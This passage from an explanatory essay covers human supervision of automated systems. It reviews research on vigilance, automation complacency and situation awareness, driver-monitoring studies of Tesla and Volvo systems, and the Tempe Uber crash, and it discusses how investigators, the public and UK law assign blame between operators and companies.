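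Rats and jumping spiders show a similar decline, so weak character is a poor explanation for it. The size of the decline in a car is harder to estimate. Volunteers in the classic experiments saw about 30 targets an hour, whereas the supervisor of a reliable machine may wait 100 hours for one. But a driver watches a changing road, and her own safety depends on what she sees. Klein and Feltmate warn against generalising from laboratory tasks to situations that do not match them.

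### Automation complacency

Complacency depends less on how long a supervisor has been watching than on how reliable the machine has been and what other tasks the supervisor has. In their 2010 review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

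This could happen to the pharmacy technician. The robot fills bottles correctly for weeks, while the phone keeps ringing. She starts to glance at the screen between calls, then between every second or third call. Nothing goes wrong, so she has no reason to check more often. When the robot finally picks up the wrong tablet, she is writing down a phone message. She may miss the error even if she is wide awake, ten minutes into her shift, and very good at spotting wrong tablets when she looks.

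### Out of the loop

A supervisor can also look at the right place at the right time and still respond slowly because she has lost track of what is going on. Mica Endsley, an engineer who has studied pilots and other operators, calls knowledge of what is going on "situation awareness." It has three parts: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

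People who control a machine by hand keep this knowledge current as they work. A driver who steers through a wet bend feels how much grip the tyres have and judges from that how fast she can take the next one. If the car steers itself, she doesn't feel this through her hands. She is "out of the loop", meaning the control loop of sensing, acting and correcting. When she suddenly has to take over, she must work out how fast the car is going, what is beside it and why she is needed before she can choose what to do.

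In the 1990s Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea by giving people an expert system, a program that made recommendations, for a navigation task. After the program failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions on their own. People's awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept while working with the program. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness partly to vigilance problems and complacency, so being out of the loop overlaps with both. They also blamed the change from active to passive processing of information, which would reduce awareness even in someone who never looked away.

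### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already brought many of these problems together in five pages. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants where operators watch over automatic control. She argued that designers often automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable, but then leave operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which are usually the hardest.

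An operator who monitors an automated plant may have to take over in an emergency. An experienced operator moves the plant smoothly to a new level with a few small actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Because physical skills fade without practice, an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when she takes over, just when the plant is behaving strangely and she needs more skill than usual. She also needs to know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but a monitor who has to act within seconds doesn't have that time.

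The other task is monitoring. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to check them. That person cannot check each decision as it happens, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Even that may fail, because a good automatic controller compensates for a developing fault, and the results still look acceptable. A car's steering system, for example, could correct for a slowly deflating tyre until it reached its limit, and then return control to the driver when the car was already hard to keep on course.

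Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Her paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and some of its claims are too strong. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely abnormalities, but Mackworth's volunteers continued to detect many targets even as they missed more over time. Her point about fading skills also applies less to owners of Level 2 cars, who still steer by hand on many trips. Neither problem undermines her central claim that if the supervisor gets worse as the machine improves, some of the benefit of the improvement is lost.

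### What a better machine is worth

An invented example shows how much of the benefit of more reliable automation could be lost to inattention. A car needs its driver to intervene once every 100 hours, and she is inattentive 10 per cent of the time. If her lapses occur at random, she misses one needed intervention in ten, or one every 1,000 hours. The manufacturer then improves the car so that it needs her only once every 1,000 hours. She comes to trust it and is now inattentive half the time, so she misses one needed intervention in two, or one every 2,000 hours. The tenfold improvement in the car has only halved the rate of missed interventions.

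The number of misses per hour is the number of needed interventions per hour multiplied by the share of time when attention is absent:

| Hours between needed interventions | Attention absent | Hours between misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

The driver would have received the full tenfold benefit if she had stayed as attentive as before, and no benefit if she had stopped watching altogether. A driver who started out more careful would lose the whole benefit before she stopped watching altogether. If her attention was absent only 5 per cent of the time in the old car, she missed one intervention every 2,000 hours, and she would miss them at the same rate in the new car if her attention were absent 50 per cent of the time.

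In this example, the driver is inattentive in every miss. If each miss leads to a crash, a crash database will show an inattentive driver in every case, whether drivers in general are inattentive 10 per cent of the time or 50 per cent. The database leaves out the times when drivers intervened and prevented a crash. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the crash records alone whether a few careless people are failing at a manageable job or whether most people would eventually fail at it.

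The example simplifies the real relationship. Drivers may look away mostly on straight, empty roads where the car hardly ever needs them, which would make misses rarer than the table suggests. The example also assumes that an attentive driver always steps in.

### What drivers do with their eyes and hands

In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando and colleagues recorded 16 Tesla owners driving their own cars on free-flowing highways. As soon as the owners switched Autopilot on, glances downwards and towards the centre screen rose above 18 per cent, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32 per cent. Vigilance takes time to decline, so drivers whose behaviour changed this quickly were not simply getting tired of watching. They seem to have treated switching on Autopilot as permission to look elsewhere.

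*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* uses data from 290 occasions when a driver switched Autopilot off in normal highway driving. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on, and fewer of them were related to driving.

In a trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, volunteers drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for four weeks. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the volunteers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

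Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, applied the same analysis to groups of ten, ten and nine people. In the second half of the month, these drivers were more likely to be distracted or have their hands off the wheel when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Two groups got worse from the first half to the second. The third was highly distracted from the start, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that these drivers may have driven more on the kinds of road where the system works well, and so learned to trust it sooner.

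IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that the third group was distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time they used the system. Some news coverage gave that figure for all 29 drivers. The groups were small, and the figure measures distraction rather than crashes. Drivers may also choose to use Pilot Assist when the road is easy, which would make some of the extra distraction less dangerous than it looks.

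IIHS also studied 14 people who had never used partial automation and who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) reports that they covered more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, which was generally enough to stop the warnings from escalating. Like the Williston driver, they had learned to satisfy the warning system. A Tesla owner interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said, "There's been a few times I forgot to do the nudging."

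### How long it takes to respond

Other researchers measure how long drivers take to resume control. When Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, disengaged on real roads, drivers took over in 2.4 seconds if both hands were off the wheel and 1.8 seconds if at least one hand was on it. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 feet (19 metres) in the extra 0.6 seconds.

Such figures are close to a best case for a Level 2 driver, because the system tells her that it is handing over. If the car has not detected a hazard, it gives no alert, and the driver has to realise herself that the car will not act. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) point out that most takeover research is about systems that alert the driver, so researchers know less about the harder case where she gets no alert.

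*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared how drivers in a simulator responded to three developing hazards when driving manually and with hands-off automation. With automation, they made their first relevant manoeuvre later and left less time to collision (the time before the car would have hit the hazard if nothing changed). Most drivers acted in anticipation of the hazard when driving manually, but reacted to it when the car was driving. There was little sign that automation delayed their first look at the hazard. The one significant difference was for a pedestrian who did not step out, and the researchers thought it might be a chance result. The delay therefore seems to occur mostly between seeing the hazard and acting.

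### Eyes on the road, and still a crash

The clearest demonstration of that delay is a set of test-track experiments at Volvo Cars. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 106 people supervise a car that appeared to drive itself almost perfectly. The car relied on a hidden arrangement that included a safety driver in the back seat. After half an hour, the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary inflatable car or garbage bag. The test car did not brake or warn anyone.

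The 76 drivers in the two experiments that Pipkorn and colleagues later reanalysed knew what their job was. Sixteen had written instructions, and the other 60 had classroom training that taught them the system might not handle objects in the lane. A researcher watched each driver's eyes on video and triggered a reminder after long or repeated glances away. The object in the lane was visible for a few seconds as the car came over a crest, about 11 seconds before reaching it. The vehicle in front then hid the object again until the car, travelling at no more than 70 km/h (43 mph), was about 3 seconds away.

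Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object, though they were looking at it. None of them braked, and about half did not begin to steer. The rates in the table below come from the counts that Pipkorn and colleagues report.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off the wheel | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Met the inflatable car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
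| Met the garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the car would handle the situation | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Drivers hit the inflatable car about as often as the garbage bag, so a reasonable judgment that a bag is safe to run over does not explain the result. Keeping their hands on the wheel also made no clear difference, but trust did. Drivers with high and low trust both showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but those with high trust began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust. Almost all the drivers who crashed said afterwards they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it might not.

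This suggests that many of the drivers saw the object, waited for the car to avoid it, and ran out of time. "Inattention" and "distraction" describe this poorly. An investigator watching a video of such a crash on a public road would see a driver looking straight ahead and doing nothing, and might not understand why.

The result is limited because drivers rated their trust after the event, so those who had just crashed may have remembered trusting the car more than they did. They were also on a closed track with researchers in the car, which may have made a real danger seem unlikely. Attention was part of the problem too, since 70 per cent of those who crashed had spent relatively little time looking at the road ahead during the previous half-hour. Although these drivers were looking at the object by the end, their earlier inattention may have meant that they learned less about how the car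 behaved or were slower to work out what was happening.

The experiment also changes the figures in the invented example. If a quarter of attentive drivers fail to act, the driver of the original car, who is inattentive 10 per cent of the time, would miss about 33 per cent of the needed interventions instead of 10 per cent, or roughly one every 300 hours instead of every 1,000.

### When inattention is a choice

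None of this research fully explains why a safety operator would stream a television show. The vigilance decrement affects people who are trying to watch but cannot keep it up. The streaming on Vasquez's account began before the drive could have tired her, and the Delray Beach driver switched on Autosteer only seconds before he hit the truck.

Complacency fits better, and the NTSB used the term for Vasquez. But the experiments behind the concept mostly involve people dividing their attention between assigned tasks. Tagging events on Uber's tablet was an assigned task, but streaming a talent show was not. Experience with a reliable machine can explain why looking away felt safe, but not why someone chose to break a clear rule.

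Any of the Volvo drivers could have chosen to keep her eyes on the road for the whole month, yet all three groups were more distracted with the automation than without it. Someone planning for a fleet of such cars should expect more distraction, even without knowing which drivers will be distracted. The group result shows little about how much an individual driver was at fault, and it can't show whether she was watching when she needed to intervene.

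The evidence also shows that some people can supervise automation. On the Volvo track, 55 of 76 drivers avoided the object with about three seconds' clear view of it, including all 26 who did not trust the car to avoid it. Morando and colleagues had 290 disengagements to analyse because drivers had decided to take over. But people cannot supervise with the near-certainty that a system needs if the supervisor is its only protection. The 28 per cent failure rate among trained drivers on the Volvo track is far too high for that, even though the situation was designed to catch them out.

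### What might help

Cameras that track the driver's eyes are better at catching deliberate distraction than the waiting seen on the Volvo track. A camera with a live alert could easily have detected Vasquez's long and repeated looks down. Victor and colleagues found that reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, even though the reminders were triggered by a person watching video rather than by a finished product. But all 76 drivers received reminders when they needed them, so 28 per cent crashed despite good monitoring. That rate does not show how many more would have crashed without it.

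Products on sale have often done worse. IIHS researcher Alexandra Mueller said that many of the safeguards the institute rated in partly automated cars did not adequately check whether the driver was looking at the road or ready to take control. Many also gave reminders too late or too gently, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. Crashes in these cars are therefore weak evidence against monitoring itself.

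Requiring drivers to hold the wheel seems to help in some situations and not others. It made no difference on the Volvo track, where drivers had to realise that the car would not avoid an object. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which the car drifted out of its lane without warning, and more drivers intervened successfully if the car made them hold the wheel after they had ignored reminders to look at the road. A driver holding the wheel can feel an unwanted turn. This might have mattered in Mountain View, where Autosteer steered out of the lane, but less in Culver City, where the car drove straight into a parked fire truck.

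There is good laboratory evidence that breaks help people stay vigilant. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, reduced or removed the vigilance decrement. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both missed targets and slow responses. Industry guidance for safety operators allows two hours between breaks, which by comparison is a long time for attention to decline. But shorter shifts would do little for the Tesla owners who looked away as soon as Autopilot came on.

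Mackworth also found that telling volunteers how well they were doing helped, while urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. This suggests that a warning in the owner's manual may be a poor main safeguard. Feedback is hard to give when failures are rare, because there is usually nothing to report, but an employer can review cabin video with its operators or test them in a simulator. Bainbridge advised against making the real machine fail more often to keep people alert, since they would then stop trusting it.

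Another approach is to give the person something to do. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates this kind of monitoring on a computer, describes the benefit of occasionally returning control to the operator as well established in experiments. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores a related idea, in which the machine and the person share a task throughout. In a car, this could mean steering assistance that stops if the driver does not steer too. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that less precise lane-keeping might make drivers steer more and trust the car less, but such a system would be hard to advertise, and a car that wanders in its lane creates other risks.

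How much a second operator helps depends on whether the two people are inattentive at different times. If each is inattentive half the time, independently of the other, both are inattentive a quarter of the time. In the invented example, a miss would then come every 4,000 hours instead of every 2,000. If a quiet road and a reliable car make them relax together, or each assumes that the other is watching, the gain shrinks and could disappear. A colleague's presence may also discourage deliberate distraction. The NTSB thought so after Tempe, but it had not measured the effect.

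All of these measures are meant to make the supervisor more reliable. But Bainbridge wrote that if a fault becomes dangerous within seconds and gives no warning, the response has to be automatic rather than left to a supervisor, whatever it costs. Automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in its Volvos, is one such response. Where no reliable automatic response exists and failure would be unacceptable, she advised against building the system.

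## Why does blame settle on the person at the controls?

Even careful, trained people predictably miss some failures. Blame still tends to fall on the supervisor, partly because of how people look for causes once they know something has gone wrong.

### Working backwards from the crash

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was easier to foresee than it was. Suppose a manager at the pharmacy warehouse replays the camera footage after the patient falls ill. She knows that the robot is about to pick up the wrong tablet, so she spots the mistake at once. The technician saw the same few seconds among hours of correctly filled bottles, and nothing made them stand out.

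Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge conduct. On the same road one lap before the Tempe crash, Vasquez looked down for far longer than she did just before the car hit Herzberg. Nobody was crossing, so nothing happened, and without the later crash that look would probably have gone unnoticed. In *Death By Uber 4*, a human factors critique of the crash investigations, Marc Green calls judging a decision by its outcome "resulting".

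People also tend to look for the last act that could have prevented the harm. The "critical reason" behind NHTSA's 94 per cent figure is often a failure to perform such an act. This habit exposes anyone who supervises automation to blame, because her job is to be the last safeguard. If the machine does harm that she could have stopped, her failure to stop it comes after the machine's error and every decision about design and staffing.

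An old and influential model of accidents encourages the same focus. Bracco and Ivaldi (2023) describe the row of five dominoes that Herbert Heinrich used to explain industrial injuries. The first three are the worker's ancestry and social environment, personal faults and unsafe act, and the last two are the accident and the injury. Managers can prevent the injury by removing a domino, but in this model every cause they could remove is a fact about the worker.

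Investigators also need a stopping rule, because they can always ask "why?" once more. Green traces the Tempe crash back from Vasquez's lapse to automation complacency, then to Uber's failure to manage that risk, then to Arizona's weak oversight. He argues that the facts do not determine where to stop, and that the choice depends on the investigator's purpose. According to *Unreliable numbers*, an article on errors caused by poor design, the search typically stops at a human operator. The article adds that a device's log can mislead investigators. If the device mishandles a user's attempt to correct a mistake, the log may record the result as what the user intended.

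A person's lapse is a convenient place to stop an investigation. It seems to need no explanation, since everyone knows people get distracted, and the remedy is cheap. Investigating further can also be unwelcome. The trade magazine Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents* warns that investigators sometimes identify causes but leave them out of the report, often because of organisational politics.

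Still, every investigator has to stop tracing causes somewhere, and stopping at the company is also a choice, since an investigator could go on to ask which investors or competitors made Uber hurry. It is reasonable to stop where someone could have acted differently and where a change would prevent further accidents. In Tempe, both Vasquez's conduct and Uber's management meet that test.

### A lapse on video

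A lapse is much easier to see than a design decision. A camera in the Uber car recorded Vasquez looking down and then gasping. The decisions to remove the second operator and to suppress emergency braking happened months earlier, in offices, and investigators had to reconstruct them from documents and interviews.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) followed the news coverage of the crash. Early headlines reported that a self-driving Uber had killed a pedestrian. After the release of the video, which television channels showed repeatedly, reporters began to focus on the safety driver as the cause. Tempe's police chief gave a newspaper the preliminary view that Uber was probably not at fault, and would not rule out charges against the backup driver. The NTSB published its preliminary report, which detailed the software failures, two months after the crash.

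People also tend to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. A viewer who sees Vasquez look down will readily conclude that she was careless. The video doesn't show the 72 earlier laps on which nothing went wrong. Blaming a person may also be emotionally easier than blaming an institution, a point *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* makes in summarising the work of the psychologist James Reason.

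### The moral crumple zone

Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility when an automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The operator may have had only limited control over what the system did. Elish thinks this can happen without anyone setting out to find a scapegoat.

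One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission later found systemic problems in how the plant was run, but it too wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

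Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the automation handed control back to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. At the most extreme angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. French investigators named a combination of factors, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems, the crew's response and their training, but American headlines emphasised the pilots.

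In discussing Flight 447, Elish describes certification rules under which an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. The official definition of a Level 2 car has a similar effect because it makes the driver responsible throughout.

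She also describes an exception, in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, a computerised radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six massive overdoses. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician might repeat the dose. The *New York Times* blamed a "computer mistake". Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because they could not see the malfunction and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had placed the fault with the manufacturer.

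This comparison makes her idea more precise. Blame is likely to settle on an operator when the accident becomes news before anyone has investigated it and the operator could apparently have done something. Tempe met both conditions, but it is a less clear case than Three Mile Island because Vasquez could see the road and controlled where she looked.

### Do investigators mostly blame people?

Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea and relied heavily on news coverage, so her cases cannot show how often official investigators blame the operator. Researchers who have counted the NTSB's findings have reached conclusions that seem incompatible at first.

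In *People or systems?*, Holden (2009) argues that blaming people is both a basic psychological tendency and an industry norm. He looked at 27 accidents that the NTSB had investigated, and according to Green, a human was the cause in 26 of them (96 per cent).

In *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, Holloway and Johnson tested the complaint that investigators stop as soon as they find someone to blame. They took all 114 full accident reports that the NTSB adopted between 1996 and 2004, covering aircraft, trains, ships, road vehicles, pipelines and hazardous materials. Working separately, they each split the causal statements into single causes and sorted these into categories. Organisations accounted for about half of the causes and individuals for just under a third. Depending on the analyst, only 15 or 16 reports named individuals but no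 organisation, while between 33 and 40 named organisations but no individual.

Both counts can be right, because a report can name both a pilot and an airline. Holden's figure measures how often a person appears among the causes, while Holloway and Johnson's measures how often the person appears alone. Aviation was the only area where Holloway and Johnson found individual causes in more reports (70 to 73 per cent of the 30) than organisational causes (63 per cent).

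The complaint that the NTSB ignores organisations is therefore wrong, at least for its major investigations in those years. But a report can name an organisation without ranking its role as a probable cause. The table below uses Holloway and Johnson's counts for 21 highway reports to show how often the NTSB listed each kind of finding as a probable cause, the first rank, rather than as a contributing factor.

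| Kind of finding | Ranked as probable cause (Holloway's count) | Ranked as probable cause (Johnson's count) |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | 20 of 29 (69%) | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| Regulation | 8 of 18 (44%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Company | 7 of 18 (39%) | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Design | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |

The ranking in Tempe, with the operator first and the company second, follows this pattern. The low figure for design needs some care, because in both reports that Holloway and Johnson quote, the design finding is about a bus interior that made injuries worse. A missing seat belt doesn't cause a bus to leave the road, so it belongs among the contributing factors. The figures for companies and regulators are harder to explain this way. *Distribution of Causes in Selected US Aviation Accident Reports*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, also found that wider issues were more likely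 to appear as contributory causes than primary ones.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. According to ThePrint, the Indian report on an Air India Express crash that killed 21 people in 2020 named the pilot's failure to follow procedures as the probable cause. It listed systemic failures, including a faulty personnel policy, as contributing factors.

Some investigators have objected to listing the operator first. In 2017, NTSB staff drafted a probable cause for a helicopter crash in Frisco, Colorado, that put the pilot first. Robert Sumwalt, then a board member, objected that it "points to the last person who made the last mistake". The board instead put first a pre-flight check that drained the hydraulic pressure, and the lack of a clear alert, and listed the pilot's actions below them. The consultancy Aerossurance describes the exchange in *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples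 (and the Bad Apple Index)*, its running tally of NTSB aviation reports. Sumwalt was chairing the board two years later when it listed Vasquez first.

By Aerossurance's informal count, the share of reports whose probable cause blamed the crew fell from 69 per cent for the first eight reports after the start of 2016 to 50 per cent for 17 reports by May 2021. The count includes half points and subtracts a whole point for a report that praised the crew. Without that subtraction, the later figure would be 56 per cent.

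Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) reports that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, blamed "deep underlying systemic failures" when she opened the January 2026 meeting on a midair collision near Washington that killed 67 people. Courts do not always blame the operator alone either. The Miami jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver but ordered only Tesla to pay punitive damages.

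### Green's objection to the Tempe ranking

Green agrees with nearly all of the NTSB's analysis of the Tempe crash, which is why he finds its conclusion "astonishing". The agency explained that people are poor at passively monitoring reliable automation and that Uber had done too little about it, then ranked Vasquez's inattention above Uber's failings as a cause. Green thinks the causes should follow from the analysis. Uber had far more time, knowledge and money to prevent the crash than Vasquez had in her last few seconds.

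He considers whether the NTSB was using "probable cause" to mean the event closest in time to the crash, a usage he traces to Jerome Lederer, who headed an early US air safety board. But he argues that if closeness in time was the test, the NTSB applied it inconsistently. Herzberg was walking into the car's path in the same few seconds that the software was failing to recognise her, yet the agency listed her action as a contributing factor and did not list the software's failure at all. Lederer himself disliked the label "pilot error". Elish notes that in 1974 he called for more informative categories, such as pilot error "induced by design of aircraft".

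The NTSB said that Vasquez's inattention led directly to the crash and that Uber's practices made her inattention likely. Both can be true, so the agency did not, strictly speaking, contradict itself. Green is more convincing when he says that it did not explain why it put her inattention first, and that readers who see only the first line will think she was to blame.

He also considers "automation complacency" a circular explanation, because investigators infer that an operator was complacent from the fact that she crashed, then use her complacency to explain the crash. This is a fair warning about how investigators use the term, but it doesn't apply to experiments in which researchers measure how people divide their attention before anything has gone wrong.

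The evidence is against Green's boldest claim, which is that Vasquez's looking away made no difference, because very few supervisors would have avoided Herzberg even if they were watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. Most of the supervisors on Volvo's test track avoided the obstacle, though unlike Vasquez, they had not already driven past the same spot 72 times.

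He also treats the Uber car as a Level 3 vehicle, whose supervisor could expect a timely request to take over. But Vasquez was a safety operator, and companies employ safety operators to watch the road because they cannot yet rely on their prototypes to signal when a human must take over.

### How people divide blame between driver and car

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) tested whether the public judges drivers and automated cars by the same standard. They asked people to consider hypothetical cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. A primary driver operated the car, and a secondary driver could step in. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

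When only one driver made a mistake, for instance when the secondary driver wrongly took over from a primary driver on a safe course, participants put more blame on that driver, whether human or machine. In other cases, the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it. If one driver was a human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less for its error than they otherwise would have.

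Participants readily blamed the machine when it alone was at fault. They blamed it less only when a human had also erred, so simple reluctance to blame a machine cannot explain the result. Nearly every crash in which supervision fails, including Tempe and the Autopilot crashes, involves errors by both. Awad and colleagues warned that the public might underreact to faults in automated cars, and that juries might therefore be a poor way to set safety standards for them.

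Beckers and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, examined whether people make allowances for automation's effect on a driver's ability to respond. Participants judged how able the driver was to avoid a crash, and how responsible the driver, the vehicle and its manufacturer were. They recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver.

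The researchers recommended making the public more aware of the human factors problems in automated driving. This may not be enough, since their participants already understood that the driver was less able to respond.

Both experiments used short written cases, which leave out most of what a jury hears over several weeks. They also measured the opinions of members of the public rather than trained investigators.

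### The case for holding supervisors to account

There are good reasons, apart from bias, to hold a supervisor responsible. Vasquez accepted a job whose main duty was to watch the road, and other road users, who had not agreed to take part in the test, depended on her to do it. A Tesla owner who switches on Autosteer has also accepted a notice saying that he must stay attentive. These commitments would mean very little if no one could hold people to them.

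Some breaches are also choices. The threat of punishment is unlikely to stop a supervisor's attention from fading during a long watch, but the risk of losing her job or going to court may affect whether she decides to start watching a television show. Treating every breach as a product of the system also overlooks the operators who worked the same shifts under the same managers and kept their eyes on the road.

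Finally, spreading responsibility across a system can leave no one accountable. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on the "problem of many hands", in which so many programmers and executives contribute to a product that the responsibility of key individuals becomes hard to see. A finding of "inadequate safety culture" doesn't identify any individual as responsible. The Yavapai County Attorney declined to prosecute Uber, and no individual manager faced charges.

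Medicine has had the same argument. One systematic review found that just under 10 per cent of hospital admissions involve unintended harm from care, almost half of it avoidable. British governments responded in part by promoting a "no blame culture", meant to encourage staff to learn from errors. *No Blame No Gain?* argues that a "responsibility culture" should replace it, because holding someone responsible for an avoidable error is not the same as blaming them. A nurse can acknowledge her part in an error, explain it and help to put it right without anyone condemning her.

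Deterrence is the weakest part of this argument as it applies to Tempe. It depends on people expecting to get caught, and Uber rarely looked at its cabin videos. Regular checks would probably have done more to keep operators off their phones than the remote chance of a criminal trial. Prosecuting only the operator also gives managers little reason to make those checks.

### Learning and punishment

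Supporters of a "just culture" accept that some conduct deserves punishment, but want to keep punishment separate from learning. In a common version, an employer responds differently to three kinds of conduct. Someone who makes an honest mistake gets support, and the employer looks for what led to the mistake. Someone who has drifted into a risky shortcut gets coaching, and the employer asks why the shortcut was attractive. Someone who knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk faces discipline.

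The practical argument is that people who fear punishment have reason to hide their errors, so their employer hears about a problem only after it has hurt someone. *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, a study of healthcare workers, describes fear of blame, discipline and legal exposure as an important barrier to openness. Vasquez talked to the police at the scene and later to the NTSB. An operator who has followed her case might well say nothing after a future crash, and investigators would lose a witness.

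Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, calls human error "a symptom of trouble deeper inside the system". On this view, an investigator who finds a lapse should ask why it seemed reasonable at the time. The answer may still reflect badly on the operator, but it is more likely to lead to something an employer can fix.

A just culture does not settle Vasquez's case. Streaming a show throughout a trip, against a known rule, looks like knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk. But if many of her colleagues were also using their phones and managers seldom checked, it looks more like a shortcut that Uber had allowed to become normal. Nobody knows how common phone use was among her colleagues. Whoever decides which of the three descriptions fits is also as open to hindsight bias as any other investigator.

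### Moving responsibility by law

The United Kingdom has instead decided in advance who will answer for an automated car's driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 became law in May 2024 and applies in Great Britain. It allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings so they can intervene immediately.

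Each authorised vehicle must have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, regulators can act against the company, for example by fining it or withdrawing the authorisation. A company that gives regulators false safety information, or withholds safety information from them, may be committing a crime.

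The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she has immunity from offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. She still has other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. The car can prompt her to take over, but it must give her time. If she has not taken control by the end of that period, she loses the immunity.

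Compensation works similarly. Under a 2018 Act, when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to establish blame, much as accident investigators do in aviation. In 2025 the government said it intended to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

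Under the Act, a car does not count as self-driving if its safety depends on someone watching it. This rule avoids the moral crumple zone, but it also means the Act does little for people who do have to watch. A driver using a Level 2 system such as Autopilot gets no immunity, and neither would a safety operator whose job is to monitor a prototype and step in at once. A carmaker can avoid the duties of an authorised company by selling its system as driver assistance, although the Act lets the government stop it from advertising the car with terms such as "self-driving".

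## Does changing a category change what people conclude?

British law assigns responsibility for a self-driving car before anything goes wrong, whereas the editors of an incident database can only offer annotators a code for oversight failure and cannot make anyone act on it. To test whether the code changes what people conclude, researchers could give two groups of annotators the same incident reports and offer the code to only one group. They could then ask other people to read the finished records and say whom they blame and what they would change. It is unclear whether anyone has run such a trial. The closest evidence comes from researchers who analysed one accident by several methods or gave readers several accounts of it, and from a change of terms in medical-device standards.

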